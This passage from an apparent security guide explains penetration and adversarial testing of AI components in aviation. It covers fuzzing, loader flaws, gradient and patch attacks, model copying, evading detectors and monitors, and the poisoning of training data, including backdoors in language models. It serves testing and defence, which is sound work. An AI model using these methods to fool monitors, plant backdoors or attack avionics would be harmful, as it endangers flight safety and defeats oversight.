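| Database loader | Altered, truncated and outdated files | A wrong width distorts a correct network output |
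| Network loader | Unsigned, altered and outdated files | The whole interface |
| Debugging connector | Reading and changing memory | An attacker could copy or alter the network |
| Log download | Deleting records and reading them without permission | Logs may hold images and the network's confidence scores |

After a false offset, investigators would want logs of the image, the corners that the network marked and its confidence in each one. But an attacker with the same logs could see which approaches made the network least certain, and get most of the benefit of an oracle attack without sending any inputs. Testers therefore check who can download the logs and whether someone could erase the traces of an attack.

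### Fuzzing

A fuzzer makes small changes to valid inputs, sends them to the program and monitors the result. If a changed input makes the program crash, freeze or run code that earlier inputs didn't reach, the fuzzer keeps that input and changes it again. It can try millions of combinations that engineers wouldn't think to test.

In *GDL90fuzz* (2022), Turtiainen, Costin and colleagues applied fuzzing to GDL-90, a data format that many ADS-B receivers use to send traffic reports and other data to flight apps on pilots' tablets. The team recorded genuine messages from receivers, altered them with a widely used fuzzing program and sent the altered versions to the apps over a network, as a receiver would. Of the 16 configurations they tested, 9 crashed, froze or behaved abnormally.

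The result is several years old, and the vendors may have fixed the faults since. It mainly concerns tablet apps, which do not go through the certification that installed avionics do. A crash also does not mean an attacker could take control. But the method needed only recorded traffic and free software, so a vendor could have run the same tests before release.

Fuzzing the landing aid takes more preparation, because its defences block most altered data before it reaches the code being tested. Suppose each database record ends with a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the record to reveal accidental damage. A randomly altered record has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching its checksum. At 1,000 records a second, only about one a minute would get through. So the testers have the fuzzer recalculate the checksum after every change. For the digital signature, they attack the signature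 check itself, then switch it off and fuzz the code it protects.

Once the checks no longer block it, the fuzzer can set the runway width to zero, a negative number or 65,535 metres. Since the aid multiplies by this width to calculate distance, a width of zero would put every runway zero metres away. A well-written loader rejects such values. If a loader accepts them, testing on approach images would not reveal the fault, because every database in normal use has sensible widths.

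Some faults appear only after many inputs. Butcher gives the example of a set of tests that finds no faults despite achieving full coverage under a demanding aviation measure, which requires every condition in the code to be shown to affect a decision. When engineers run the same tests without resetting the program in between, coverage is again 100%, but a buffer overflows, meaning that the program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. In the landing aid, a malformed image might leave a small block of memory occupied. If 10,000 such images filled the memory, the display would freeze after about five and a half minutes at 30 images a second. A fuzzer that restarted the unit after every image would miss this fault.

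Fuzzing readily detects crashes, but an AI component can give a wrong answer without crashing. A network that marks the wrong corners still returns four plausible positions in the normal format. Fuzzing the camera input therefore tests the code that receives the image, and testers need other methods to check the network's answer.

### Crossing from one network to another

Few attackers could start inside the landing aid, so the testers start with control of the maintenance laptop. From there they try to load their own file onto the aid. If the aid runs it, they try to send messages to the cockpit display, and then to imitate another instrument on the same connection.

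The developer's diagram shows no link between the landing aid and the autopilot, but the testers check the equipment itself because it may differ from the design. The display computer may pass data to other systems, or an installer may have left a port open after a software update. An attacker could then use the landing aid, which only advises pilots, to reach equipment that does more than advise.

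Lomas describes how testers score such a path. They consider what preparation the attacker needs, from public information to insider knowledge. They also consider whether the attack is possible at any time or only in one phase of flight, and what skill and equipment it requires. The result is a protection score from 0 (no protection) to 30. Testers have to calculate the risk for every possible step through every part of the system, because a path through three well-protected units may be harder for an attacker to take than one through a single forgotten connector.

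### From a finding to a repair

Suppose the testers find that the loader accepts old versions of the network. They take the first release from a second-hand unit and load it from the laptop. Its signature is valid because the manufacturer signed the file four years ago. The developer replaced this version because it misplaced the runway by up to 6 metres in low sun on wet tarmac. Anyone with a few minutes at the laptop could reinstall it, along with that error.

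The team judges how serious the loader's flaw is by tracing its effect to the cockpit. The comparison with satellite position blanks the display only when the two positions differ by more than 15 metres, so it would not catch a 6-metre error. On a 45-metre-wide runway, the aircraft would still be over the tarmac, but the pilots would be correcting towards a false centreline shortly before touchdown. If the developer's safety engineers rate that as a major effect, the flaw gets the same rating. If the old version had differed only in how fast it ran, the same flaw might have had no safety effect.

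ED-202A distinguishes an ordinary bug from a vulnerability, which can break the system's security if someone triggers it, deliberately or not. A bug can later become a vulnerability. Butcher notes that a bug may be harmless only because a filter keeps out the data that would trigger it, and that a later change to the software can expose it. Retraining a network can do this without anyone editing the code. Suppose the program that calculates distance fails when a runway corner lies outside the image. The bug is harmless if the original network never marks a corner there, but if the retrained network sometimes does, an attacker could exploit the bug.

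Butcher lists four ways a manufacturer can deal with a vulnerability: repair it, add a protection in front of it, rely on a protection elsewhere in the aircraft, or accept it if the risk is low enough. If the manufacturer chooses one of the last three, it records the choice and the reasons in a vulnerability dossier. The landing aid's developer decides to give each network file a version number and make the loader reject any file with a lower number. It could have asked airlines to lock up their laptops instead, but then the aid's safety would depend on every maintenance base.

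That repair creates a new problem, because airlines will want to go back to the previous release if a new one is faulty. The developer therefore adds a separate signed permission that allows one named unit to return to one named version. In the retest, the team repeats the original attack, then attacks the repair by copying the permission from one unit to another, using it twice and cutting the power during an update. It also repeats the earlier tests of the loader, since the new code may have broken something.

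A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The system may be sound, or its remaining bugs may pose an acceptable risk, but Butcher points out that a badly planned test can also miss bugs. A reader can tell these cases apart if the report lists the interfaces tested, the hours spent on each and the attacks that failed, but not if it only records "no vulnerabilities found".

### The FAA's ground systems

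Penetration testers on the ground face larger and older systems. On 1 April 2026, the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) published *FAA Does Not Effectively Secure Its High-Impact Systems Supporting the National Airspace System*. The audit covered 45 systems whose compromise could have severe or catastrophic effects on American air traffic. The FAA had not always rated these systems as high-impact. A 2021 DOT OIG audit examined how the agency had come to rate systems with safety-critical functions as low or moderate impact.

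The FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 of the 16,245 security controls required across the 45 systems, or 11.3%, according to the summary in HSToday's *OIG*. That averages about 41 of 361 controls per system. For 15 of the systems, the FAA had chosen controls from an outdated edition of the NIST catalogue. MeriTalk's *FAA Falls Short on Securing 45 Critical Systems, OIG Says* reports that the stricter requirements for high-impact systems include controls tied to penetration testing.

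FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* reports that the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed officials between October 2024 and January 2026. This was not a penetration test, so the figure of 11.3% describes the FAA's own records. It is a poor guide to the chance of a successful attack, because one missing control may expose a system more than 20 others combined.

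The audit's findings on record-keeping matter more to testers. The FAA tracked some vulnerabilities only in its own database and not in the department's central one, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General finds weaknesses with FAA's security controls for high-impact systems*. If testers found a flaw in a traffic prediction tool, another office with the same software might never hear of it. (The FAA's database is called SMART, but is a different system from the planning platform of that name.)

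FAA officials blamed limited funds, technical constraints and operational complexity, and said that many existing systems would need major changes or replacement. FDD's *Audit Finds Federal Aviation Administration Delinquent in Cybersecurity Practices* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues that these reasons do not explain the use of outdated standards. That criticism is fair for the paperwork, since updating a security plan needs no new hardware, but less fair for the controls themselves, which a decades-old system may be unable to run. The FAA accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations and plans to carry them out by 31 December 2026.

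GAO's July audit was more favourable about the FAA's procedures, finding that its processes for certifying aircraft and authorising its own systems were in line with key federal practices. But the FAA had fully achieved only three of its seven objectives for protecting its networks, as Biometric Update noted. The two audits are compatible, since an agency can have a sound procedure and still be years behind in applying it.

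In January 2023, a contractor's error corrupted a database file in the service that sends safety notices to pilots. The FAA stopped departures across the country, and FDD reports that nearly 10,000 flights were delayed. This was not an attack, but a penetration test that loaded damaged files into a copy of the service might have exposed the weakness.

### Live aircraft, test benches and simulators

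The best-known penetration test of a complete airliner took place in September 2016, on an old Boeing 757 that the US Department of Homeland Security had bought and parked at the airport in Atlantic City, New Jersey. The trade magazine *Avionics* reported on a November 2017 conference talk by Robert Hickey, who managed the department's aviation security research. He said that his team got into the aircraft's systems by radio within two days, without an insider's help or touching the aircraft. The team used equipment of a kind that could pass through airport security.

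Hickey did not disclose which systems the team had reached or what it could do there, because the details were classified. Boeing said that it had observed the test and been briefed on the results, and that it firmly believed the test had revealed no cyber vulnerabilities in the 757 or any other Boeing aircraft. Both accounts could be true if, for instance, the team reached a communications unit that Boeing does not consider a route to anything important. Outsiders cannot tell without the details. The test is reasonable evidence that someone can contact an airliner's electronics by radio, but it provides no evidence that they could fly the aircraft.

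Testing on a complete aircraft covers the real wiring, the real mix of equipment and any installation mistakes. Other test setups leave out some of these but are cheaper or less risky.

| Setting | Realism | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in service | Complete, including an airline's own modifications | Lost flying time and an inspection afterwards | A hidden fault that appears on a later flight |
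| Retired aircraft | Complete, but often an old design | Buying and maintaining an aircraft | Radio signals that reach other aircraft |
| Test bench | Real units with simulated surroundings | Certified units and specialist staff | A missing connection that hides an attack path |
| Simulator | Only as good as its model | Low for each extra run | A result that does not hold for real equipment |

*Building an Avionics Laboratory for Cybersecurity Testing* (Strohmeier et al., 2022) describes the test bench of the Cyber-Defence Campus, a research centre of the Swiss defence ministry. Such a laboratory lets researchers send false signals to real avionics without needing an aircraft. The 2024 attacks on collision avoidance show why such a laboratory is worth the money, since they confirmed on certified equipment a weakness that earlier studies had only simulated.

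Testers of the landing aid can use a simulator to fly 10,000 approaches overnight with a false runway width, and the bench to check whether the loader accepts the false file in the first place. They need an aircraft only to check that the installed aid has no path to the autopilot. They can do this by tracing the connections on a parked aircraft, without attacking it.

### Who gets to test

Manufacturers and regulators are wary of tests on aircraft that will fly again. Airlines and manufacturers told GAO, for an October 2020 report, that a test may change a setting without anyone noticing until the aircraft is back in service. GAO still recommended periodic independent testing, but the FAA rejected the recommendation because it believed that any testing of the fleet in service could corrupt aircraft systems and put safety at risk.

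Testing an aircraft in service also carries a legal risk. DO-355A, the industry's standard for such aircraft, warns that invasive testing, such as injecting code, puts a delivered aircraft's airworthiness certificate at risk because the aircraft may no longer match its approved design. The authorities could then ground it. The Aerospace Industries Association therefore treats direct testing of operational aircraft as a last resort. It wants manufacturers, suppliers and airlines to work together on methods for testing in laboratories or other controlled environments. It also recommends that manufacturers let airlines try new technology on a test bench before installing it. An airline that bought the landing aid could use such a test bench to check the loader for itself.

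The concern is well founded for invasive tests on aircraft in service, but it does not apply to tests on a bench or a retired aircraft, where access is the main obstacle. The association's paper would limit detailed information to a select group of trusted people. Its working group included staff from manufacturers, airlines, the FAA and EASA, but nobody from a university. Under these arrangements, the companies with the most to lose from a bad result would largely decide who does the testing.

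Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found software for the Boeing 787 on an unprotected Boeing server. In August 2019 he said that flaws in one component might help an attacker move from less sensitive networks towards more sensitive ones. Boeing replied that it had tried his scenarios in its laboratory and on an aircraft, and that other defences had stopped them. Santamarta could not show that his attack worked because he had no 787 to test, and outsiders could not check Boeing's claim.

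Cooperation can avoid this stalemate. Avionics manufacturers helped Ziazi and colleagues test false controller messages, and the team still published an unwelcome result. Manufacturers could do the same for an AI component by lending researchers a bench unit with the release version of the network, provided the researchers agree to report any flaw privately first. Researchers would have to accept a possibly long delay before publication. Hickey estimated that changing one line of avionics code costs a million dollars and takes a year.

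## How do testers try to fool a model through its inputs?

Fuzzing rarely reveals when the landing aid's network has marked the runway corners in the wrong place, so testers use evasion attacks to find these errors. They search for the change to an input that causes the largest error, considering only changes an attacker could make.

Testers treat fooling a model as an optimisation problem. Let x be an image taken during a landing approach, y the true positions of the runway corners, f the network that locates those corners, and L a measure of its error, such as the distance in pixels between the true and predicted corners. The tester searches a set of allowed changes for the change d that makes L(f(x + d), y) as large as possible.

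The changes that testers allow represent the attacker's access. If every pixel may change by up to 4 of its 256 shades, the attacker must have got into the connection between the camera and the computer, because nobody could alter a whole image this way from the ground. If testers allow only patterns inside a five-metre square beside the runway, the attacker needs to be able to paint the ground there. Changes in roll angle and contrast don't require an attacker, because turbulence and cloud produce them.

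*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) defines adversarial robustness as an algorithm's ability to give the same outputs when its inputs vary within a region. Testers can disprove robustness for that region with one successful attack, but failing to find an attack doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might have found one.

### Projected gradient descent

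The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It needs white-box access, meaning that the testers have the network's design and settings, as they do when a developer hands over the network file for a penetration test. For the landing aid, it works like this:

1. Take an approach image and add a small random change to each pixel.
2. Run the network and calculate the error in the corners.
3. Calculate the gradient, which indicates for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's settings, but here the settings stay fixed and the image changes.
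4. Move every pixel one small step in the harmful direction.
5. Return any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value. This step is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, perhaps 50 times, and keep the image with the largest error. Then start again from a different random change, in case the first search got stuck.

Each round replaces d with P(d + a × sign(g)), where g is the gradient, a is the step size and P is the projection. For example, with a limit of 4 and a step of 1, a pixel that starts at shade 120 might move to 121, 122, 123 and then 124. A further step to 125 would exceed the limit, so the projection would return it to 124.

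Such small changes matter because their effects can add up. Suppose an airline's engine-health model uses 20 sensor readings to predict how many more flights an engine can make before overhaul. A shift of 0.5% in any one reading is too small for the data checks to catch, but it changes the prediction by 5 flights. Random errors of this size in all 20 readings mostly cancel out, and typically change the prediction by about 22 flights. Projected gradient descent pushes every reading in the harmful direction, so the changes add up to 100 flights. An image has millions of inputs, so the change to each one can be even smaller.

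The engine example is a calculation, not a test result, and it assumes that the attacker can alter the readings. Someone with that much access to a maintenance system might change the prediction directly. An evasion test of an engine-health model is therefore most useful where the readings pass through another company's systems before reaching the model.

### A five-pixel error on the approach

The landing aid calculates distance by multiplying the camera's focal length by the runway's width and dividing by the width measured in the image. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels and a runway 45 metres wide, a measured width of 45 pixels gives 3,000 metres. If an attack shifts each measured edge of the runway outwards by two and a half pixels, the measured width becomes 50 pixels and the estimate falls to 2,700 metres.

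The aid has several possible ways to notice.

| Check | Effect of the false width | Would the check notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways offset against satellite position | A true offset of 10 metres becomes 9 | No, because the limit is 15 metres |
| Distance against satellite position | The two differ by 300 metres | Yes, unless the attacker also falsifies the satellite signal |
| Distance against height | On a 3-degree descent, the aircraft seems about 16 metres too high for its distance | Perhaps, but a small error in the altimeter's pressure setting has the same effect |
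| Change from one image to the next | A sudden attack moves the aircraft 300 metres in a thirtieth of a second | Yes, but not if the error builds up gradually |
| Closing speed against ground speed | A steady 10% error turns 70 metres a second into 63 | Yes, if the aid has an accurate ground speed |
| Shape of the runway | The corners may no longer fit a runway of the known length and width | Yes, unless all four corners move as if the aircraft were closer |

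The developer's existing check against satellite position would miss this error because it covers only the sideways offset. Extending it to distance would be easy. Pilots could also compare the aid's distance estimate with distance-measuring equipment, a radio system that usually reads in tenths of a nautical mile. The difference would be only one or two tenths, which is easy to dismiss on a busy approach.

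The shape check resembles a method in satellite navigation, where receivers use spare satellites to find a faulty one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts that method to runway images so that the system can reject faulty outputs during flight. The four runway corners provide eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the two spare measurements reveal corners that do not fit together. The check misses four false corners that are consistent with each other, and a tester with white-box access can search for such corners.

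### Patterns that survive printing

A pattern tuned to one image may stop working in the next, when the aircraft is closer and the light has changed. Testers of printed patterns, or patches, therefore use a method called expectation over transformation, which maximises the model's average error over many conditions. In each round, they pick random approach images, insert the patch at the right size and angle for each, and vary the brightness and printed colours. They then calculate the gradient for every version and use the average to adjust the patch.

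Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for the roofs of vehicles filmed by a drone. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could reproduce, then used only those in the decal. They also removed detail too fine for the camera to capture. The decal had 256 points across two metres, and each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so about seven points fell across a single pixel and blurred together.

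A decal is much less effective when it has to work on every vehicle. On 24 test images, decals tuned to one image each made the network miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the decal covered. A single decal that had to work on every vehicle made it miss 6.5%, or 3% when the decal also had to be printable. A dramatic published picture of an attack tuned to one image can therefore be a poor guide to what a real sticker would do.

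Any object on a roof can confuse a detector, so the researchers also tested an ordinary decal of the same size. Against the four object detectors, the ordinary decal was between half and nine-tenths as successful as the attack decal. One detector lost the vehicle in 5.3% of cases with the attack decal and 4.9% with the ordinary one. The landing aid's testers would need to make the same comparison, perhaps with a plain tarpaulin beside the runway.

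### Testers who see only the outputs

A researcher with a second-hand unit may have no access to the network's settings and so cannot calculate a gradient directly. This is called a black-box test. The researcher could change one pixel at a time and record the effect on the displayed distance, but with a million-pixel image, each step would take a million trials, or more than nine hours at 30 images a second. Black-box testers therefore usually search over a few quantities, such as the position, size and brightness of a shape.

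With so few quantities to vary, a gradient may not be the best guide. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) of Airbus tested a system much like the imaginary landing aid, in which a network marks four runway corners and a solver calculates the aircraft's position. They took 100 images from LARDv2, a public collection of runway images, and varied only the camera's roll and the contrast.

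Researchers compared projected gradient descent with random search and with a black-box method that divides the range of roll and contrast into rectangles. The black-box method tests a point in each rectangle, then keeps subdividing the rectangles that could still contain the largest error. With up to 10 degrees of roll and moderate contrast changes, it pushed the median position error past 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per image. Projected gradient descent levelled off at about 500 metres. It did no better than random search when only roll varied, and worse when contrast varied too. The error rises and falls many times as the image rotates, and projected gradient descent stops at the first peak it reaches because it only moves towards higher error.

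A developer who had run only the gradient search would have overstated the system's safety. But the headline median error needs careful interpretation because it combines false positions with lost detections, which Theau and Ducoffe count as errors of 5,000 metres. A landing aid would mislead the crew in the first case and blank its display in the second. Their network was also far from a finished product, with a median error of about 200 metres on unaltered images.

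Gradient searches can also fail because of how testers set them up. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, an attack on one network succeeded only 0.5% of the time, about the same as the ordinary decal's 0.3%, so the network seemed immune. The rate rose to 5.9% after the researchers changed how the search measured error and represented colours.

### Copying a model

An oracle attack can give an outsider something close to white-box access. The attacker shows a bench unit many approach images, records the distance and offset it estimates for each, and trains another network to reproduce those estimates. At 30 images a second, collecting 100,000 outputs takes less than an hour. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent on the copy and tries the resulting images on the real unit.

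A manufacturer can't limit the number of queries to a unit on someone else's test bench, as an online service can for each customer, but it could make the unit's outputs less precise. At 3,000 metres, a display that rounded distance to the nearest 100 metres would hide any change in the measured width of less than about three-quarters of a pixel. Pilots would lose the same precision, however, and a patient attacker could get around the rounding by averaging over many images.

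Attackers may not need to copy the real model if a public one has similar weaknesses. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reported that patches cut a standard detection score by up to 87.86% when the attackers knew the model and 85.48% when they did not. Later results vary much more. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal using two models and also tested it on others. Beyond the effect of the ordinary decal, theirs raised the failure rate by up to 59.6 percentage points on networks that label every pixel, but by no more than 2.6 points on any object detector.

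*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person. Such a drone moves to keep the box around the person the same size in its image, so it flies closer if the box shrinks. The researchers printed an umbrella with a pattern that made the tracker draw a smaller box. The pattern that transferred best to other models was made using a public tracking model, and it scored only 18.2% on average against those models in digital tests. It still worked on all three commercial drones the team tried, though they had no access to the drones' software.

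### Speech and navigation signals

For speech recognition, testers add noise to the sound, up to a set loudness. Ships' radio is a close parallel to air traffic controllers' speech because both use standard phrases. In *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025) searched for a single four-second block of noise that would spoil the transcript of any message. They tested two widely used speech models, Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper.

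Their search imitates evolution. It starts with random bursts of noise, scores each by how many characters it changes in the transcript, and subtracts a penalty if the noise is too loud. It keeps the highest-scoring bursts, combines parts of them, adds random changes and repeats. Noise developed on a single recording also worked on others, so an attacker would not need to know the message in advance. Whisper resisted the attack better than Wav2Vec 2.0. The researchers added the noise digitally, so the experiment does not show whether it would still work after a radio transmission.

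Counting wrong characters is also a crude measure of danger. If a transcript has "turn left heading 210" instead of "turn left heading 270", only one character in 21 is wrong, but the aircraft would turn 60 degrees too far. The researchers also trained a small program to spot transcripts with unnatural language. It might catch garbled text, but "turn left heading 210" is natural language. A test for air traffic control should count wrong call signs, altitudes and headings separately.

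To test a detector of false ADS-B reports or satellite signals, the tester needs a false signal that evades the detector and still does what the attacker wants. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an aircraft's satellite position differs by more than 10 metres from the position expected from the previous second. A tester who shifts the position by another 2 metres each second can move it 120 metres in a minute without an alarm. A real detector would probably use more evidence, such as signal strength. The tester would then look for a path that also keeps the signal strength normal, or show that the attacker's equipment could not produce one.

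### Would such attacks work in flight?

Developers have a serious objection to much of this work. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at Xwing, an American developer of autonomous aircraft, considered a network that detects other aircraft in images. They argued that an attacker in the airspace could not reliably change large parts of the image.

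The argument is persuasive for a camera pointed at the sky. An attacker could put a pattern only on the other aircraft, and a light aircraft 10 metres wide and 2 kilometres away would span only 15 pixels in an image from the landing aid's camera. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) hid aircraft from a detector with fairly small patches, but it used overhead images and inserted the patches digitally. The argument is weaker for a landing aid, because people can reach much of the ground that its camera films.

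Distance and angle still limit an attacker on the ground. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, the decal succeeded in 69.1% of cases from 19–30 metres above, but only 3.6% from 50–63 metres. When they varied the viewing angle, the success rate was 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees. An aircraft on a 3-degree approach views the runway at 87 degrees from vertical. A pattern designed for shallow angles might do better, but it would still appear squeezed almost flat in the camera image.

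The same team then printed the decal, stuck it on two model cars and photographed them so that they appeared as small as real vehicles seen from a drone. All 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights failed, and the only success came from a closer photograph, outside that range. The 21 failures do not rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation suggested, because at that rate, if the attempts were independent, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. The researchers therefore claim only that the true rate is probably below 13.3%.

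*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports stronger results for the attacker. On stored images, a roof patch cut a car detector's score from 56.2% to 6.0%, although a random patch also cut it to 20.0%. Printed roof patches, filmed from about 40 metres up, reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, including for moving cars. Results were less consistent from a drone at 60 metres, where one patch left confidence at about 75% of normal.

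Those physical measurements may be older than the paper, because its table of results cites an earlier publication by Du and colleagues. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) credits Du's team with reductions of 25% to 85% in a similar experiment. The detector, YOLOv3, is also an old design. The results are still useful for planning tests because they show that the best digital attack may not be the best one to print. Patches placed around the car reduced confidence most on stored images, but roof patches worked better once printed.

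Xie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the objection. They flew three commercial drones 10 times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres from the person with the umbrella. It came within 9 metres on six flights and within 6 metres on three, and never crashed. The two lighter drones, which normally follow from about 2 metres, crashed on six and eight flights. The team also reported a 100% success rate with full access to the tracking model, but in those trials a person carried the drone by hand.

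| Experiment | Attacker's access | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Theau and Ducoffe: runway corners | Full for the gradient search, outputs only for the rectangle search | Digital |
| Reif and colleagues: ships' radio | Outputs only | Digital |
| Shrestha and colleagues: vehicles from above | Full for two models, none for the others | Printed and photographed on model cars |
| Woo and Lee: vehicles from above | Full | Printed and filmed from a building and a drone |
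| Xie and colleagues: drones following a person | None for the three commercial drones | Flown |

The drone flights show that motion and changing distance do not always defeat these attacks. They do not show whether the attacks would work on an airliner, which approaches at about 70 metres a second and carries other instruments. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter drones crashed because they lack checks that the DJI Mini 4 Pro has. If they are right, this would support the case for combining sensors.

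Painting a pattern that makes the landing aid show a chosen false offset looks difficult, because the pattern can alter only a thin strip of pixels. Blanking the display may be easier. Testers should therefore record the two outcomes separately and measure the distance at which each begins.

### Defences and their cost

Adversarial training adds images altered by an attack to the training data, along with the correct answers. The network learns to rely less on fine details that an attacker can easily change. Some of those details also help the network with ordinary images, so its accuracy on ordinary images usually falls. Training also takes longer, because the developer has to run an attack to make each altered image.

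*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) applied this defence to an earlier version of the runway collection. The model's average error was 19.5% on unaltered synthetic images and 21.4% after digital attacks. On 103 real photographs, it was 26.3% before the attacks and 29.0% after. Moving from synthetic images to real photographs raised the error by almost seven percentage points without any attack, compared with less than three for the attacks on either set.

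The result is encouraging but narrow, because the researchers generated their training and test attacks with the same algorithms, and a new attack might do more damage. Their model also had a lower error on unaltered images than the rival models, but it differed from them in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. To measure that effect, a developer would train the same network with and without attacked images and test both versions on ordinary approaches. If adversarial training cut the worst error under attack from 300 to 100 metres but raised the usual error from 20 to 30 metres, the model would be less accurate on ordinary flights in exchange for protection against a rare event.

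Input and output monitors check for signs of an attack without changing the network. Xie and colleagues tested two on recordings of their patterned umbrella. PercepGuard checks whether the tracked box moves and changes size as it would for a person. It flagged 60.7% of the original attacks, but only 2.8% after the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it. VOGUES also checks the person's posture. It raised alarms more often on recordings with an ordinary umbrella (66.3%) than on the redesigned attacks (52.4%), so its alarms did not indicate an attack.

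Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for a cockpit. PercepGuard raised false alarms in 0.7% of ordinary cases. If a landing-aid monitor had the same rate per image, a two-minute approach at 30 images a second would produce about 25 false alarms. The developer could require several alarms in a row before blanking the display, but this would give a brief attack more time to work.

Formal verification can rule out an attack instead of searching for one, by proving mathematically that no change within a defined set can move the network's output beyond a limit. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes work by Kouvaros and colleagues that applies this to networks that estimate an aircraft's position. Gariel and colleagues considered such methods hard to scale to the large networks used for images, and pointed out that conditions such as "any weather" are difficult to express mathematically. Theau and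 Ducoffe suggest using their fast search to find the dangerous range of roll and contrast, then applying slower exact methods there. Their rectangle search excluded more than 80% of the range of roll angles within 10 rounds, but its guarantee assumes that the error changes gradually, which is not true if the network suddenly stops detecting the runway.

Redundancy works best when the second source fails for different reasons. The uneven results of Shrestha and colleagues suggest that a second network of a different design may resist a pattern that fools the first. An instrument that does not use a camera is even more independent. But if each source is wrong on one approach in 1,000, and the aid blanks whenever the two disagree, it will blank on about two approaches in 1,000 without any attack.

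## How do testers look for poisoned data, hidden triggers and planted instructions?

A second network of a different design may resist a painted pattern, but it offers little protection if both networks learned from the same poisoned images. Poisoning puts a fault in the model before testers receive it. A backdoor is especially hard to find because the model behaves normally until the attacker's trigger appears. Language-model assistants have a related weakness, since an attacker can plant instructions in the text they read during use.

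Suppose someone adds 250 images to the landing aid's training set. In each one, an orange tarpaulin lies beside the runway and the marked corners are 10 metres too far left. The network might learn to shift the corners whenever an image contains such a tarpaulin. It would still pass its normal tests, because ordinary approach images contain no orange tarpaulins.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the US National Academies' report on testing AI for the Air Force, calls testing every possible trigger "intractable". Testers therefore check where the data and models came from, then plant their own backdoors to see whether their monitors detect them.

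### Checks along the supply chain

For the landing aid, the checks might look like this.

| Stage | What an attacker could do | What testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Add altered images or place an object in the scene | Who filmed each approach, and whether the files have changed since |
| Labelling | Move the marked runway corners | Whether the corners fit the aircraft's recorded position |
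| Pre-trained network | Hide a backdoor before delivery | The supplier, the exact version and its behaviour in backdoor tests |
| Training and testing | Swap training images or remove difficult test cases | Who can edit each set, and whether archived data produces a similar network |
| Updates and retraining | Replace a file or get altered scenes into the next training set | The file's signature, and the images on which old and new versions disagree |

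To detect edits, the developer records each image's cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if the file does. A matching hash does not show that the scene was free of tampering when it was filmed. The National Academies warn that an adversary can poison training data through camouflage or deception, without breaking into a computer. Someone could do this to the landing aid by laying out the tarpaulin on the day of filming.

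Labels are easier to check because the developer knows each runway's surveyed position and roughly where the aircraft was, and can use these to calculate where the runway's corners should appear in the image. With the camera described earlier, one metre at a distance of 3 kilometres covers one pixel, so a 3-metre error in the aircraft's recorded position would move the calculated corners by about 3 pixels. Comparing the labels with the calculated corners could expose labels that someone had moved by 10 pixels, but not by 2.

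Some backdoors work without false labels. An attacker could add the tarpaulin only to images in which the aircraft really is 10 metres right of the centreline. Every label would be correct, but the network might learn to associate the tarpaulin with that offset. Testers can look for objects that appear unusually often with one label, but they have to think of the right kind of object to check.

A developer can rarely inspect all the data behind a pre-trained network. The draft European standard described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* covers poisoned pre-trained components as well as poisoned datasets. To check for a poisoned component, testers can take pre-trained networks from two unrelated suppliers, train both on the same runway images and investigate where they disagree. This costs more and does not help if the runway images themselves are poisoned.

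The test images need their own protection. If an attacker removes every image of a wet runway from the test set, a network that fails on wet runways will pass. The National Academies recommend isolating the model, test data and testing tools during development.

Updates can introduce a fault into a product that was sound when it entered service. Pen Test Partners' *Airbus Navblue Flysmart LPC-NG issues* (2024) examined a tablet app that calculates take-off thrust and braking on landing. The version they tested stored its performance data in plain text with no integrity check, so someone could alter the files on the tablet or intercept an update. The app is not an AI component, but a file of neural network parameters without such a check would be open to the same attacks.

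Retraining a model on images collected in service helps it keep up with new conditions, but also lets outsiders influence what it learns. If someone leaves a tarpaulin beside a runway for months, images of it may end up in the next training set. Testers can run the old and new networks on the same 10,000 approaches and inspect the few dozen where the outputs changed most. They will still miss a backdoor if none of those approaches contains its trigger.

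### How little poisoned data is enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes a few poisoned examples in language models, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

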